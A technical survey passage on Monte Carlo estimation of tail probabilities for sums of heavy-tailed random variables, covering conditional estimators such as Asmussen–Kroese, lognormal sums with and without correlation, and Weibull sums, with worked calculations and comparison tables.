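Sampling n − 1 of the terms and conditioning on them removes very little variance when the terms are subexponential. The large term is equally likely to be any of the n, so with probability (n − 1)/n it is among the sampled ones, and the estimator is then 1, just as under plain sampling. Asmussen (2018), in *Conditional Monte Carlo for sums, with applications to insurance and finance*, proves that the ratio of the estimator's variance to that of plain sampling tends to 1 − 1/n, which is a 10% reduction for ten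 terms.

A short run can hide the problem. Asmussen and Binswanger estimated a ruin probability whose exact value is 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, using mixture claims, ρ = 0.8 and 1,000 samples. Plain sampling gave (1.0 ± 2.0) × 10⁻³, where the error is large enough to show that the estimate is useless. Holding back the last term gave (8.2 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁵, which is nearly six times too small but has an apparent error of only 4%. For a geometric N, the last term is the large one in a fraction 1 − ρ of the cases, here a fifth, and a fifth of the exact value is 9.4 × 10⁻⁵. Apparently none of the 1,000 samples contained a large term among those drawn, so the run gave a fairly precise estimate of only the cases where the last term is the large one.

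### Discarding the largest term

Asmussen and Binswanger's remedy is to hold back whichever term is the largest. Draw all n terms, sort them as X_(1) < … < X_(n), and throw the largest away. Given the other n − 1 values, the discarded one is distributed like a fresh draw from F conditional on exceeding X_(n−1), the second largest. For any x, therefore,

P(X_(n) > x | the rest) = F̄(max(x, X_(n−1)))/F̄(X_(n−1)).

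Let S_(n−1)* be the sum of the n − 1 values kept. The total exceeds u exactly when the largest term exceeds u − S_(n−1)*, so the estimator is

Z = F̄(max(X_(n−1), u − S_(n−1)*))/F̄(X_(n−1)).

They proved that this method is logarithmically efficient for regularly varying terms with α > 1. According to them, it was the first efficient method for any rare-event problem with heavy tails, and it was unusual because it did not use importance sampling. In a test with Pareto claims, ρ = 0.91 and u = 1,000, a run of 1,000 samples gave an estimate of (5.3 ± 0.6) × 10⁻³, compared with a Panjer value of 5.4 × 10⁻³. Plain sampling gave (6.0 ± 4.8) × 10⁻³.

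The relative error is not bounded, though, and the denominator is the reason. A second-largest value y that is well below u turns the estimate into roughly F̄(u)/F̄(y), and such values have density n(n − 1)F̄(y)f(y) in the tail. Squaring the estimate and integrating leaves

E[Z²] ≈ n(n − 1) F̄(u)² ∫ f(y)/F̄(y) dy,

and the integral of f/F̄ up to a fixed fraction of u grows like −log F̄(u). So E[Z²]/p² grows logarithmically as p shrinks. That is slow enough for logarithmic efficiency, but it never levels off.

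### Requiring the last term to be the largest

Asmussen and Kroese removed the denominator with a symmetry argument. Exactly one of the n terms is the largest (ties have probability zero), and each is equally likely to play that part. Hence

P(S_n > u) = n P(S_n > u, X_n is the largest).

Now sample only X_1, …, X_(n−1), with sum S_(n−1) and maximum M_(n−1). The last term is the largest if it exceeds M_(n−1), and it brings the sum above u if it exceeds u − S_(n−1). It must do both, so the conditional probability is one value of the tail function, and the Asmussen–Kroese estimator is

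Z = n F̄(max(M_(n−1), u − S_(n−1))).

The proof of bounded relative error for a fixed n takes two lines:

1. If S_(n−1) ≤ (n − 1)u/n, then u − S_(n−1) ≥ u/n; otherwise the largest of the n − 1 sampled terms is at least their average, so M_(n−1) > u/n. Either way, Z ≤ n F̄(u/n).
2. Hence E[Z²] ≤ n F̄(u/n) p, and since p ∼ n F̄(u), the ratio E[Z²]/p² is at most F̄(u/n)/F̄(u) in the limit, which tends to n^α.

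Ghamami and Ross (2012), in *Improving the Asmussen–Kroese-Type Simulation Estimators*, attribute the estimator's strong performance to this maximum. Asmussen and Kroese's own proof divides the second moment into three parts, according to the sizes of the two largest sampled terms. They believed their estimator was the first with bounded relative error in a heavy-tailed setting.

A calculation by hand shows the estimator at work. Take n = 4, u = 1,000 and F̄(x) = (1 + x)^(−3/2).

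- The draws (0.4, 2.1, 0.7) have sum 3.2 and maximum 2.1. The fourth term must exceed 996.8, and Z = 4 × 997.8^(−3/2) = 1.27 × 10⁻⁴, within half a percent of the true value.
- The draws (600, 1, 0.5) have sum 601.5. A fourth term of 398.5 would be enough to cross the threshold, but it must also exceed 600 to be the largest, so Z = 4 × 601^(−3/2) = 2.7 × 10⁻⁴.
- The draws (250, 250, 250) give the highest value Z can take, 4 × 251^(−3/2) = 1.0 × 10⁻³. That is only eight times the true probability.

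The middle case shows why the newer estimator needs no denominator. Suppose Asmussen and Binswanger's method discards the largest of four values and keeps 600, 1 and 0.5. The discarded value must have exceeded 600, so the sum must have exceeded 1,000, and their estimator equals 1. The two estimators agree on average because such a triple occurs far less often in the older method, where it requires two terms of at least 600, than in the newer one, where it requires only a single term of 600.

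For this four-term sum the relative errors follow from the formulas above and from a variance formula that appears further down.

| Method | Largest possible value of one sample | Relative error of one sample | Samples for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1 | 89 | 785,000 |
| Holding back the last term | 1 | 77 | 590,000 |
| Asmussen–Binswanger | 1 | 3.4 | 1,100 |
| Asmussen–Kroese | 0.0010 | 0.03 | 1 |

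The symmetry identity also makes importance sampling on a single term work, because it counts only outcomes in which that term is the largest. Asmussen and Kroese drew X_n from a Pareto distribution with the very small index 1/log u and left the distributions of the other terms unchanged. The squared relative error then grows no faster than log u, whereas it grows like (log u)^n if all n terms are changed this way. Taking the exact conditional expectation over X_n turns this importance sampler into their other estimator, so the conditional version always has the smaller variance.

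### Results for the queue

When the number of terms is random, the procedure draws N first, then N − 1 terms, and uses N in place of n. The sum cannot exceed u when N = 0, so Asmussen and Kroese drew N conditional on being at least 1 and multiplied the result by ρ. They compared methods for α = 0.5 and 1.5, for traffic intensities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and for thresholds at which the single big jump approximation equals 10⁻², 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹¹.

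Their tables list a "relative error" that differs from the one defined earlier. It is half the width of the 95% confidence interval divided by the estimate, after 10 million samples. The figures make sense only as percentages, and multiplying them by 16 gives the relative error of a single sample. Those for ρ = 0.5 are typical:

| α | Approximate probability | Delayed hazard rate twisting | Asmussen–Binswanger | Asmussen–Kroese |
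|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10⁻² | 0.253% | 0.111% | 0.045% |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.515% | 0.144% | 0.044% |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.702% | 0.146% | 0.044% |
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.855% | 0.153% | 0.044% |
| 1.5 | 10⁻² | 0.282% | 0.161% | 0.077% |
| 1.5 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.514% | 0.201% | 0.044% |
| 1.5 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.703% | 0.152% | 0.044% |
| 1.5 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.854% | 0.149% | 0.044% |

The variance reduction is the square of the ratio of two such figures. For service index 1.5 (α = 0.5), Asmussen and Kroese report that their estimator reduces the variance 5 to 14 times compared with Asmussen and Binswanger's (the largest ratio in their table is nearer 15) and 33 to 529 times compared with delayed hazard rate twisting. For α = 1.5, the reductions calculated from their figures are about 3 to 23 times and 10 to 530 times, respectively.

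These factors look modest next to the four-term example, where the variance falls by a factor of about ten thousand from one conditional estimator to the other. The difference comes from N. Even if the tail value in Z were constant, Z would be proportional to N, and a geometric N conditioned on being at least 1 has relative error √ρ. After 10 million samples this gives 1.96√0.5/√10⁷ = 0.044%, the figure in six of the eight rows, so the errors in the table come mostly from the randomness of N.

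The randomness in N is easy to remove because the distribution of N is known. Stratification fixes in advance how many samples use each value of N. A control variate subtracts a multiple of N − E[N], which has mean zero and cancels most of the fluctuation. With α = 0.5, ρ = 0.25 and probabilities of 10⁻⁵ or less, either technique cuts the figure from 0.031% to below 0.0005%, reducing the variance by a factor of more than 3,800. They hardly help hazard rate twisting, whose error comes mainly from the randomness of the terms in the sum.

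The test is not very demanding for α = 0.5, because the single big jump approximation is already accurate, as it is for the Lévy sum. Its error here is at most about 0.1%. The rows with α = 1.5 and probabilities near 10⁻² are a harder test. At ρ = 0.75 the approximation is 1.00 × 10⁻², adding the first correction for the ordinary terms gives 1.40 × 10⁻², and the simulation gives 1.53 × 10⁻². The estimator's error is also largest there, at 0.114%, and control variates reduce it only to 0.074%, so in this case much of the error comes from the terms.

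Bounded relative error with a random N requires that N is not too variable. For ordinary Pareto tails, Asmussen and Kroese's condition amounts to a finite moment E[N^(2α+4)]. In the pure Pareto case, the two-line proof needs only the slightly weaker condition that E[N^(2α+2)] is finite, because Z is at most N F̄(u/N) ≤ N^(1+α)u^(−α). A geometric N has finite moments of every order, so it satisfies both conditions. The mixture sampler in Dupuis, Leder and Wang's *Importance Sampling for Sums of Random Variables with Regularly Varying Tails* also allows a random N, but under the stronger condition that E[z^N] is finite for some z > 1, which a geometric N satisfies for any z between 1 and 1/ρ.

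### Relative error that vanishes

Hartinger and Kortschak showed in 2009 that, for a fixed number of Pareto terms, the relative error tends to zero, which is stronger than staying bounded. *On Error Rates in Rare Event Simulation with Heavy Tails* (Asmussen and Kortschak, 2012) works out how fast.

In a typical sample none of the n − 1 sampled terms is large, so Z = n F̄(u − S_(n−1)), and a Taylor expansion gives

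Z ≈ n F̄(u) + n f(u) S_(n−1).

The first part is a constant. All the randomness sits in the second part, which is smaller by a factor of about αS_(n−1)/u. If the terms have finite variance, which for Pareto terms means α > 2, then

Var(Z) ∼ n²(n − 1) Var(X) f(u)²,

and the relative error falls like 1/u. For α < 2 the rare samples that contain a large term dominate the variance. It is then asymptotically n²(n − 1)k F̄(u)³, where the constant k depends only on α, and the relative error falls like u^(−α/2). For α = 3/2 the constant is about 11.5, which is where the relative error of 0.03 in the four-term example comes from. (At α = 2 with infinite variance, a slowly growing integral replaces Var(X).)

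Since the mean of S_(n−1) is known, the estimator Z can be improved by subtracting n f(u)(S_(n−1) − E[S_(n−1)]), which cancels the leading fluctuation in the expansion and leaves the estimator unbiased. For ten terms with α = 3 and a probability of about 10⁻⁸, the formulas give a relative error for one sample of 0.8% before the correction and about 0.2% after it.

When α < 2 this correction makes the estimator worse, because S_(n−1) has infinite variance and so does the corrected estimator. For 1 < α < 2 Asmussen and Kortschak split the event according to whether the second-largest term exceeds u/(2(n − 1)). If it does, at least two terms are large, which has a very small probability. In this case they draw two terms conditional on being large and count how often the sum exceeds u. If it does not, they condition on the largest term and use importance sampling for the others, with a heavier-tailed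 density so that the weighted terms have finite variance. The relative error then falls like 1/u again. *New efficient estimators in rare event simulation with heavy tails* (Robert and Nguyen, 2014) gives further estimators whose relative error vanishes.

Few other methods have this property. Asmussen and Kortschak name the samplers of Blanchet and Glynn and of Dupuis and colleagues, and consider both much more complicated to use. Blanchet and Glynn's sampler works directly with the queue's random walk, without the geometric sum.

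A vanishing relative error is less useful in practice than the name suggests. It vanishes because n F̄(u) becomes exact in the limit, and Asmussen and Kortschak remark that for a fixed number of samples their confidence interval for 1 < α < 2 is of the same order as the error of n F̄(u). The estimator is most useful at moderate probabilities, where n F̄(u) is off by a few percent or by half, and its usefulness there comes from its bounded relative error.

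### Many terms

The estimator deteriorates as n grows with u fixed. The bound n F̄(u/n) rises and eventually passes 1, so a single sample can exceed 1 even though it estimates a probability. For α = 3/2 and u = 1,000, this happens at n = 66. Ghamami and Ross warn that beyond that point the estimator may not beat plain sampling, and they suggest going back to F̄(u − S_(n−1)), which never exceeds 1.

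They also found a way to stop sampling early. Suppose that after j draws the maximum and the sum together already exceed u. Whatever the remaining draws turn out to be, a later term that exceeds the current maximum M_j will bring the total above u. The only open question is whether the largest of the n − j remaining terms exceeds M_j, and the answer has an exact probability:

Z = n(1 − F(M_j)^(n−j))/(n − j), where F = 1 − F̄.

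In the hand calculation with 600 as the first draw, sampling stops at once because 600 + 600 > 1,000, and the estimate is (4/3)(1 − F(600)³) = 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. Drawing the 1 and the 0.5 as well changed only the fifth digit. In tests with Weibull terms, early stopping reduced the variance by a few percent at most, so its main benefit is shorter computing time.

Ghamami and Ross gained much more when N is random. They stratify over the small values of N, group all the large values in a last stratum where N serves as a control variate, and reuse one set of draws for every n in each run. Compared with a control variate alone, this reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 830 in six Weibull examples, though each run took 4 to 4.5 times as much computing time. Nearly all of the improvement came from the treatment of N. Switching estimators for large n contributed little because large values of N are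 improbable.

### What the method needs

The symmetry identity requires exchangeable terms, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent terms with a common distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones. If the terms have different distributions, a sum over the possible largest terms replaces the factor n, with a separate conditional probability for each. The identity does not require positive terms, although Ghamami and Ross's early stopping does.

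The method also requires the tail function of the last term given all the others. For independent terms this is F̄ itself, which for a Pareto variable is a single power. For dependent terms it depends on the sampled values, and Asmussen works it out for two kinds of dependence. When the terms are increasing functions of correlated Gaussian variables, the last Gaussian variable given the others is again Gaussian with a known mean and variance, and its tail directly gives the tail of the last term. When the dependence comes from one hidden random factor shared by all the terms, the terms are independent once that factor is sampled too, and the conditional tail is again explicit.

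Without such a formula, each sample would need its own numerical integration or simulation. Asmussen notes that if conditioning multiplies the variance by τ < 1, plain sampling can match it with 1/τ times as many samples. Conditioning therefore gains nothing if evaluating the conditional tail makes each sample take more than 1/τ times as long. The method also relies on a single term causing the event, and for Weibull terms with β above about 0.585 it is not even logarithmically efficient.

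## Lognormal sums, independent and correlated

A lognormal variable is the exponential of a Gaussian one, X = exp(μ + σG). Sums of lognormal variables model the value of a share portfolio and the combined radio interference from neighbouring transmitters. Far enough out in the tail, a lognormal sum is large because one term is large, as with Pareto sums. However, this can require probabilities well below 10⁻⁹, and at larger probabilities estimators designed for a single big jump can perform badly. Changing μ only rescales X, so the examples here use μ = 0 and vary σ.

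### What the moments hide

All moments of X are finite, with E[X^k] = exp(k²σ²/2), but E[exp(θX)] is infinite for every θ > 0, because θx eventually grows faster than the log density falls, which is roughly like −(log x)²/(2σ²). Tilting therefore fails even though the mean, variance and higher moments are all finite.

The Fenton–Wilkinson method approximates a sum of lognormal variables by a single lognormal variable with the same mean and variance. Asmussen, Jensen and Rojas-Nandayapa (2014), in *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail*, trace the method back to 1934 and warn that it can be inaccurate in the tails, particularly for few terms or large σ. *High-Resolution Tensor-Network Fourier Methods for Exponentially Compressed Non-Gaussian Aggregate Distributions* (2026) states that it severely underestimates the extreme right tail. The size of the error is easy to check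 for two terms, because the true tail probability is then a one-dimensional integral.

### Reference values

The sum of two independent terms exceeds u if the first exceeds u by itself, or if the first equals some y below u and the second supplies the rest:

P(X_1 + X_2 > u) = F̄(u) + ∫₀^u f(y) F̄(u − y) dy.

By symmetry this equals 2∫₀^(u/2) f(y) F̄(u − y) dy + F̄(u/2)², which is easier to compute because the integrand is smooth over the whole range. Substituting y = exp(σg) makes the density Gaussian, and a few dozen grid points then give three or four correct digits.

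Ben Rached and colleagues tested hazard rate twisting on two terms with σ = 1.38, which radio engineers call 6 decibels. For u = 100:

- The tail of one term is F̄(100) = 4.291 × 10⁻⁴, so the single big jump approximation is 8.58 × 10⁻⁴.
- The integral from 0 to 50 is 4.618 × 10⁻⁴, and doubling it gives 9.236 × 10⁻⁴.
- Both terms exceed 50 with probability F̄(50)² = 5.4 × 10⁻⁶.

The total is 9.29 × 10⁻⁴. The table gives the same calculation at all five of their thresholds, alongside their simulation estimates, each from 100,000 samples.

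| u | True probability | 2F̄(u) | Fenton–Wilkinson | Hazard rate twisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 | 1.47 × 10⁻² | 1.24 × 10⁻² | 1.64 × 10⁻² | 1.47 × 10⁻² |
| 100 | 9.29 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.58 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.93 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.55 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 316 | 3.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.09 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.95 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 5.79 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.67 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3,162 | 5.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.43 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

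Fenton–Wilkinson is within 4% at a probability of about 10⁻³ but too low by a factor of ten at 5 × 10⁻⁹. A check against plain sampling at u = 100 would give no reason to distrust it. The simulation estimates are accurate. Their largest error is at u = 100, where the estimate is 2.8% too high, about two standard errors for a run of that length.

For more terms, the same formula works recursively, with the tail of the sum of n − 1 terms in place of the second F̄. Transforms are the other route. The lognormal Laplace transform has no closed form, but Asmussen and colleagues use the accurate approximation

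E[exp(−θX)] ≈ exp(−(w² + 2w)/(2σ²))/√(1 + w),

where w solves w exp(w) = θσ². They also show how to integrate the transform numerically with the same relative accuracy at every θ. *Approximating the Laplace transform of the sum of dependent lognormals* (2015) extends the approximation to dependent terms and points out that numerical inversion of an accurate transform gives an accurate density.

The 2026 tensor-network paper uses Fourier transforms and handles 100 independent terms. It sets the grid's endpoint with the single big jump approximation, so that about 10⁻¹⁰ of the probability lies beyond it. This tolerance is absolute, so if the true probability is 10⁻⁹, the omitted part could be a tenth of it, or more where the approximation is too low.

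Other recent work covers less extreme levels. *Comonotonic and moment matching approximations for sums of lognormal random variables* (2026) studies approximations that make every term an increasing function of one random variable, so that the quantiles of the terms add up. *Comonotonic and moment matching approximations for sums of lognormal random variables II* (2026) gives two corrections to such an approximation. The first is more accurate for quantiles at levels between 0.25 and 0.95, with a mean absolute deviation of 1.83%, but less accurate between 0.95 and 0.999, where its deviation is 9.88% and the second's is 6.34%. The first also cuts off the upper tail, because it gives zero weight to the last interval. Neither correction can supply reference values for rare events, since even the highest of these levels corresponds to a tail probability as large as 10⁻³.

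### How slowly one term takes over

In the table, 2F̄(u) is 16% too low at the first threshold, 3% too low at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.4% too low at 5 × 10⁻⁹. Two terms with a large σ are an easy case, and the approximation n F̄(u) is less accurate for ten terms with σ = 1. At u = 116 it gives 10⁻⁵, and the true probability is about twice that. At u = 402 it gives 10⁻⁸, which is still about a fifth too low. For ten Pareto terms with α = 2, the forced jump missed less than 2% at a probability of 10⁻⁵.

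The approximation is far less accurate when σ is small. Asmussen and colleagues take σ = 0.25 as a typical yearly volatility for a share. For two terms with this σ and u = 5.44, the integral gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, while the approximation 2F̄(u) gives 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too low by a factor of 1,700.

The reason lies in the exponent (log x)²/(2σ²), which measures how rare a value x is. It is convex in x up to x = e and concave beyond. In the convex range two terms are more likely to reach a large total by sharing it, as with Weibull tails with β > 1, while in the concave range the total is more likely to be concentrated in one term. An equal split is therefore the most probable way for two terms to reach a total u below 2e, or 5.44, whatever σ is. With σ = 1.38, e is only 0.7 standard deviations above the median on the Gaussian scale, so the heavy-tailed behaviour starts almost at once. With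 σ = 0.25, it is four standard deviations above, and the equal split remains the most probable route down to a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸.

A test set for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ should therefore contain lognormal sums with both small and large σ. Sums with large σ reveal whether a method misses the big jump, while those with small σ, though formally just as heavy-tailed, reveal whether it accounts only for the big jump. In both cases the reference values have to come from integration or a transform, because n F̄(u) is too inaccurate.

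### The Asmussen–Kroese estimator on independent terms

The estimator also has bounded relative error for lognormal terms, as Hartinger and Kortschak proved in 2006 and Asmussen and Rojas-Nandayapa proved independently. The two-line proof for Pareto terms does not work here because it requires F̄(u/n)/F̄(u) to stay bounded, and for lognormal terms this ratio grows roughly like u^((log n)/σ²).

Rojas-Nandayapa, in *A Review of Conditional Rare Event Simulation for Tail Probabilities*, gives a version that also covers independent terms with different parameters. The proof has two cases, depending on M, the largest of the sampled terms. If M is at most u/(2n), then F̄(u − nM)/F̄(u) grows no faster than a fixed power of M, apart from values of M too small to matter, and the ratio's mean square stays bounded because the lognormal distribution has finite moments. If M is larger, the estimate is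 at most a constant times F̄(M), and the contribution to the second moment is of order F̄(u/(2n))³. This becomes negligible relative to F̄(u)² as u grows, because the cube of the lognormal tail at u/(2n) falls faster than the square of the tail at u.

"Eventually" covers a lot here. For two terms, the second moment of the estimator is another one-dimensional integral:

E[Z²] = 4∫₀^(u/2) f(y) F̄(u − y)² dy + (4/3) F̄(u/2)³.

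With σ = 1.38, this gives a single-sample relative error of 0.22 at u = 100 and 0.10 at u = 316, so the estimator is nearly exact and improves as the event becomes rarer. With σ = 0.25 and u = 5.44, the relative error is 19. Reaching 10% accuracy then takes about 36,000 samples, compared with 4.6 billion for plain sampling.

In the second case, a short run can also give an estimate that is too low, with an error bar that does not account for the missing probability. About 40% of the probability comes from samples in which the first term is more than three standard deviations above its median on the Gaussian scale, and only one sample in 740 is of this kind. About a quarter of runs of 1,000 samples contain none of them, and the estimates from those runs are around 40% too low.

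### Correlated terms

Share prices tend to move together, as do the signals from transmitters behind the same hill. The usual model of this dependence makes the logarithms jointly Gaussian, with covariance matrix Σ. The factor n in the Asmussen–Kroese estimator relies on the terms being exchangeable, which they are not if their means, volatilities or correlations differ.

Instead of estimating a separate probability for each possible largest term, Rojas-Nandayapa chooses a term K at random with probabilities q_k, samples all the others, and returns

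F̄_K(max(M_(−K), u − S_(−K)))/q_K,

where M_(−K) and S_(−K) are the maximum and the sum of the other terms. A good choice makes q_k proportional to P(X_k > u), so that the term most likely to be the large one is the one usually held back. The proof of bounded relative error is for independent terms. For correlated ones, the tail of X_K given the other terms replaces F̄_K.

Asmussen and Rojas-Nandayapa proved that P(S_n > u) is still asymptotically equal to the sum of the individual tails P(X_i > u) even when the terms are correlated, as long as no two are perfectly correlated. Among the terms with the largest σ, those with the largest μ dominate this sum.

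At any realistic threshold, however, correlations matter a lot. Suppose two terms have σ = 1 and correlation ρ. If the first is close to u, the second is typically around u^ρ. With ρ = 0.9 and u = 400, that is about 220, so the sum can exceed 400 even when the first term is well below 400. The limiting formula is accurate to 10% only when the correction u^(ρ−1) log u is below about 0.1, which for ρ = 0.9 happens only at probabilities below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰.

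At u = 400, numerical integration gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ for ρ = 0.9 and 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ for independent terms. The limiting formula gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ for both. With ρ = 0.9, outcomes in which at least one term exceeds 400 make up at most 6.5% of the probability.

*Efficient Simulation of Tail Probabilities of Sums of Dependent Random Variables* (Blanchet and Rojas-Nandayapa, 2011) describes importance samplers that Asmussen, Blanchet, Juneja and Rojas-Nandayapa proposed for sums of lognormals whose logarithms are jointly Gaussian. According to the paper, the four proved that all the samplers are logarithmically efficient and that the relative error of one vanishes in the limit.

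Blanchet and Rojas-Nandayapa themselves add two methods for wider classes of dependence. The first is conditional Monte Carlo with a different variable held back. A Gaussian vector is a random direction multiplied by an independent random length R, and so is any vector with an elliptical distribution, a family that includes heavier-tailed alternatives to the Gaussian. Each sample works as follows:

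1. Draw a direction θ uniformly on the unit sphere.
2. Along that direction, the sum is Σ exp(μ_i + r⟨A_i, θ⟩), where A_i is the i-th row of a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ. As a function of the length r, it is either monotone or convex.
3. The sum therefore exceeds u only for r below some r₋ or above some r₊, and a root-finding routine locates both.
4. Return P(R < r₋) + P(R > r₊).

This estimator is logarithmically efficient and never has a larger variance than plain sampling. One test used ten correlated terms whose logarithms follow a variance-gamma distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian. The single-sample relative error stayed between 6.4 and 7.0 while the estimated probability fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which implies an error of about 2% after 100,000 samples. But the estimate rises from 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ between the last two thresholds, where the true probability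 can only fall, so the real errors may be larger than the reported spread suggests.

Their second method is importance sampling, based on the fact that a sum above u must have at least one term above u/n. When the logarithms are jointly Gaussian, one can choose a term with probability proportional to P(X_i > u/n), draw it conditional on exceeding u/n, and draw the logarithms of the others from their Gaussian distribution given that term. If the sum exceeds u, the weight is Σ P(X_i > u/n)/K, where K is the number of terms above u/n. Unlike a proposal that forces one term above u, this one can produce every outcome in which the sum exceeds u. The method is also logarithmically efficient. Blanchet and Rojas-Nandayapa recommend running both methods, where both apply, and comparing the results.

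For the two-term example with σ = 1 and u = 400, direct calculation gives these relative errors for a single sample:

| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 22,000 | 5,600 |
| Hold back one term and require it to be the largest | about 0.05 | about 2,000 |
| Hold back the length R | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Force one term above u/2 | 7.3 | 1.4 |

The Asmussen–Kroese approach is by far the best for independent terms but little better than plain sampling for strongly correlated ones. When both terms have to be large, the sampled term must already be large, and the method does nothing to make that likely. With ρ = 0.9, about 96% of the probability comes from samples in which the first term exceeds 115, an event with a one-in-a-million chance. A run of 100,000 samples will probably include no such samples and give an estimate that is a few percent of the true value, with an error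 bar that doesn't reveal the problem.

Botev, Salomone and Mackinlay (2017), in *Accurate Computation of the Distribution of Sums of Dependent Log-Normals*, report the same behaviour in published estimators, including the one with vanishing relative error. These estimators work well for independent terms, but with positive correlation their variance can become extremely large, and simulations may severely underestimate both the probability and the variance. Botev et al. conclude more generally that an estimator with a weaker guarantee can be preferable outside the asymptotic regime. The table is consistent with this, since the two methods that work at ρ = 0.9 have only been proved logarithmically efficient.

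They propose a new right-tail estimator and prove that it is asymptotically efficient. It is also second-order efficient, which means that a simulation can reliably estimate the estimator's own standard error. In some realistic examples, they find its error to be orders of magnitude smaller than that of rival estimators. Second-order efficiency is still an asymptotic property, but it addresses the more dangerous part of the problem, which is that the error bar can be wrong along with the estimate.

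### The left tail

A portfolio loses money when the sum of its share values is unusually small, and exponential tilting works for this event. The tilt now has a negative exponent, f_θ(x) = exp(−θx) f(x)/E[exp(−θX)] with θ > 0, and the normalising constant is finite for every such θ. The tilt also suits the event because a sum of positive terms can be small only if every term is small, so all the terms contribute, as they do in a large Gaussian sum.

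Asmussen and colleagues turn this into a practical algorithm. The tilted density is close to another lognormal density, with parameters −w and σ²/(1 + w), where w again solves w exp(w) = θσ². Setting the mean of that lognormal equal to the target average x gives an explicit approximation to the right tilt:

θ ≈ γ exp(γ)/σ², with γ = ½(−1 − log x + √((1 − log x)² + 2σ²)).

They sample from the tilted density by drawing from a gamma distribution and rejecting a share of the draws that falls to zero as θ grows. They prove logarithmic efficiency as x → 0, even when the normalising constant is itself estimated by simulation.

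A typical test is to estimate the probability that the average of four terms with σ = 0.25 falls below 0.65. The formula gives θ = 11.4, and the exact solution is 11.1. With 100,000 samples, the estimated probability is 1.61 × 10⁻⁴, plus or minus about 1%. A saddlepoint approximation, which uses the same tilt but replaces the simulation with an expansion around the Gaussian distribution, gives 1.59 × 10⁻⁴.

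This tilt requires independent, identically distributed terms. For correlated terms, Gulisashvili and Tankov shift the mean of the underlying Gaussian vector, which amounts to tilting the logarithms. In *On the Efficient Simulation of the Left-Tail*, Alouini, Ben Rached and colleagues (2017) add a control variate for when a single component determines the left tail, and prove that the relative error vanishes in that case.

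Botev and colleagues draw the Gaussian variables one at a time, truncating each so that the running sum stays below the threshold, and also shift their means. For 20 independent terms with variances from 1 to 20 on the logarithmic scale, they estimate a probability of 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ from a million samples with a relative error of 0.9%. The mean shift alone has a relative error of 18%. In another test, on ten terms with unequal means, the mean shift fails even though the event has a probability of 0.125. Its estimate is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, with a reported relative error of 41%. The shift comes from an approximation for very small thresholds, which is poor in the body of the distribution.

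## Weibull sums: the border between heavy and light tails

The Weibull tail F̄(x) = exp(−x^β) is heavy for β < 1 and light for β ≥ 1, so changing β alone moves the test problem across the border. The same random numbers can be used for every β, because X = E^(1/β), where E is a standard exponential variable. For two terms, the integral used for lognormal sums gives the true probability at any β.

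The single big jump approximation n F̄(u) loses accuracy well before the border at β = 1. For two terms, with u set so that F̄(u) = 10⁻⁸, it is too low by 0.1% at β = 0.25, 6% at β = 0.5 and 45% at β = 0.75. At β = 1 the true probability is (1 + u)exp(−u), and the ratio of the approximation to this probability falls to zero as u grows.

### The critical exponent

For two terms, the second moment of the Asmussen–Kroese estimator Z, which requires the held-back term to be the largest, is the sum already used for lognormal terms:

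E[Z²] = 4∫₀^(u/2) f(y) F̄(u − y)² dy + (4/3) F̄(u/2)³.

The last part comes from outcomes in which the sampled term exceeds u/2 and the held-back term must exceed the sampled term. It equals (4/3)exp(−3(u/2)^β). The exponential is F̄(u/2)³. One factor is the probability that the sampled term exceeds u/2, and the other two come from squaring Z.

Apart from a power of y, the integrand in the first part is exp(−y^β − 2(u − y)^β). For β < 1 the sum y^β + 2(u − y)^β is concave in y, so its minimum is at an end of the interval, either 2u^β at y = 0 or 3(u/2)^β at y = u/2. The smaller of these values determines E[Z²] on a logarithmic scale.

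Since p² behaves like exp(−2u^β), the contribution from the middle stays below p² only if 3/2^β > 2. That means 2^(1+β) < 3, or

β < log(3/2)/log 2 ≈ 0.585.

| β | Exponent of p², divided by u^β | Exponent of the two-term part, divided by u^β | exp(−3(u/2)^β)/exp(−2u^β) when F̄(u) = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.52 | 0.00007 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.78 | 54 |

Asmussen and Kroese prove logarithmic efficiency for β below the same value, for any fixed number of terms, and remark that the condition is necessary. They divide the possible values of the maximum and sum of the sampled terms into regions, and use concavity to reduce each region to its corners. At the corners that matter, m terms each have size u/m. The m − 1 sampled terms and the squared tail of the last term together give the exponent (m + 1)(u/m)^β. Below the critical β, this exponent increases with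 m from m = 2 on, so the case of two equal terms determines the condition on β.

Above it, more terms can be worse. At β = 0.75, three equal terms give an exponent of 1.755u^β, slightly below the 1.784u^β for two.

Losing logarithmic efficiency does fairly little harm at first. With β = 0.75 and three or more terms, E[Z²] behaves like p^1.755, so the required number of samples grows like p^(−0.245), while for plain sampling it grows like p^(−1). For two terms at F̄(u) = 10⁻⁸, numerical integration gives a single-sample relative error of 4.9, so reaching 10% accuracy takes about 2,400 samples, compared with 2.8 billion for plain sampling.

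### Published experiments

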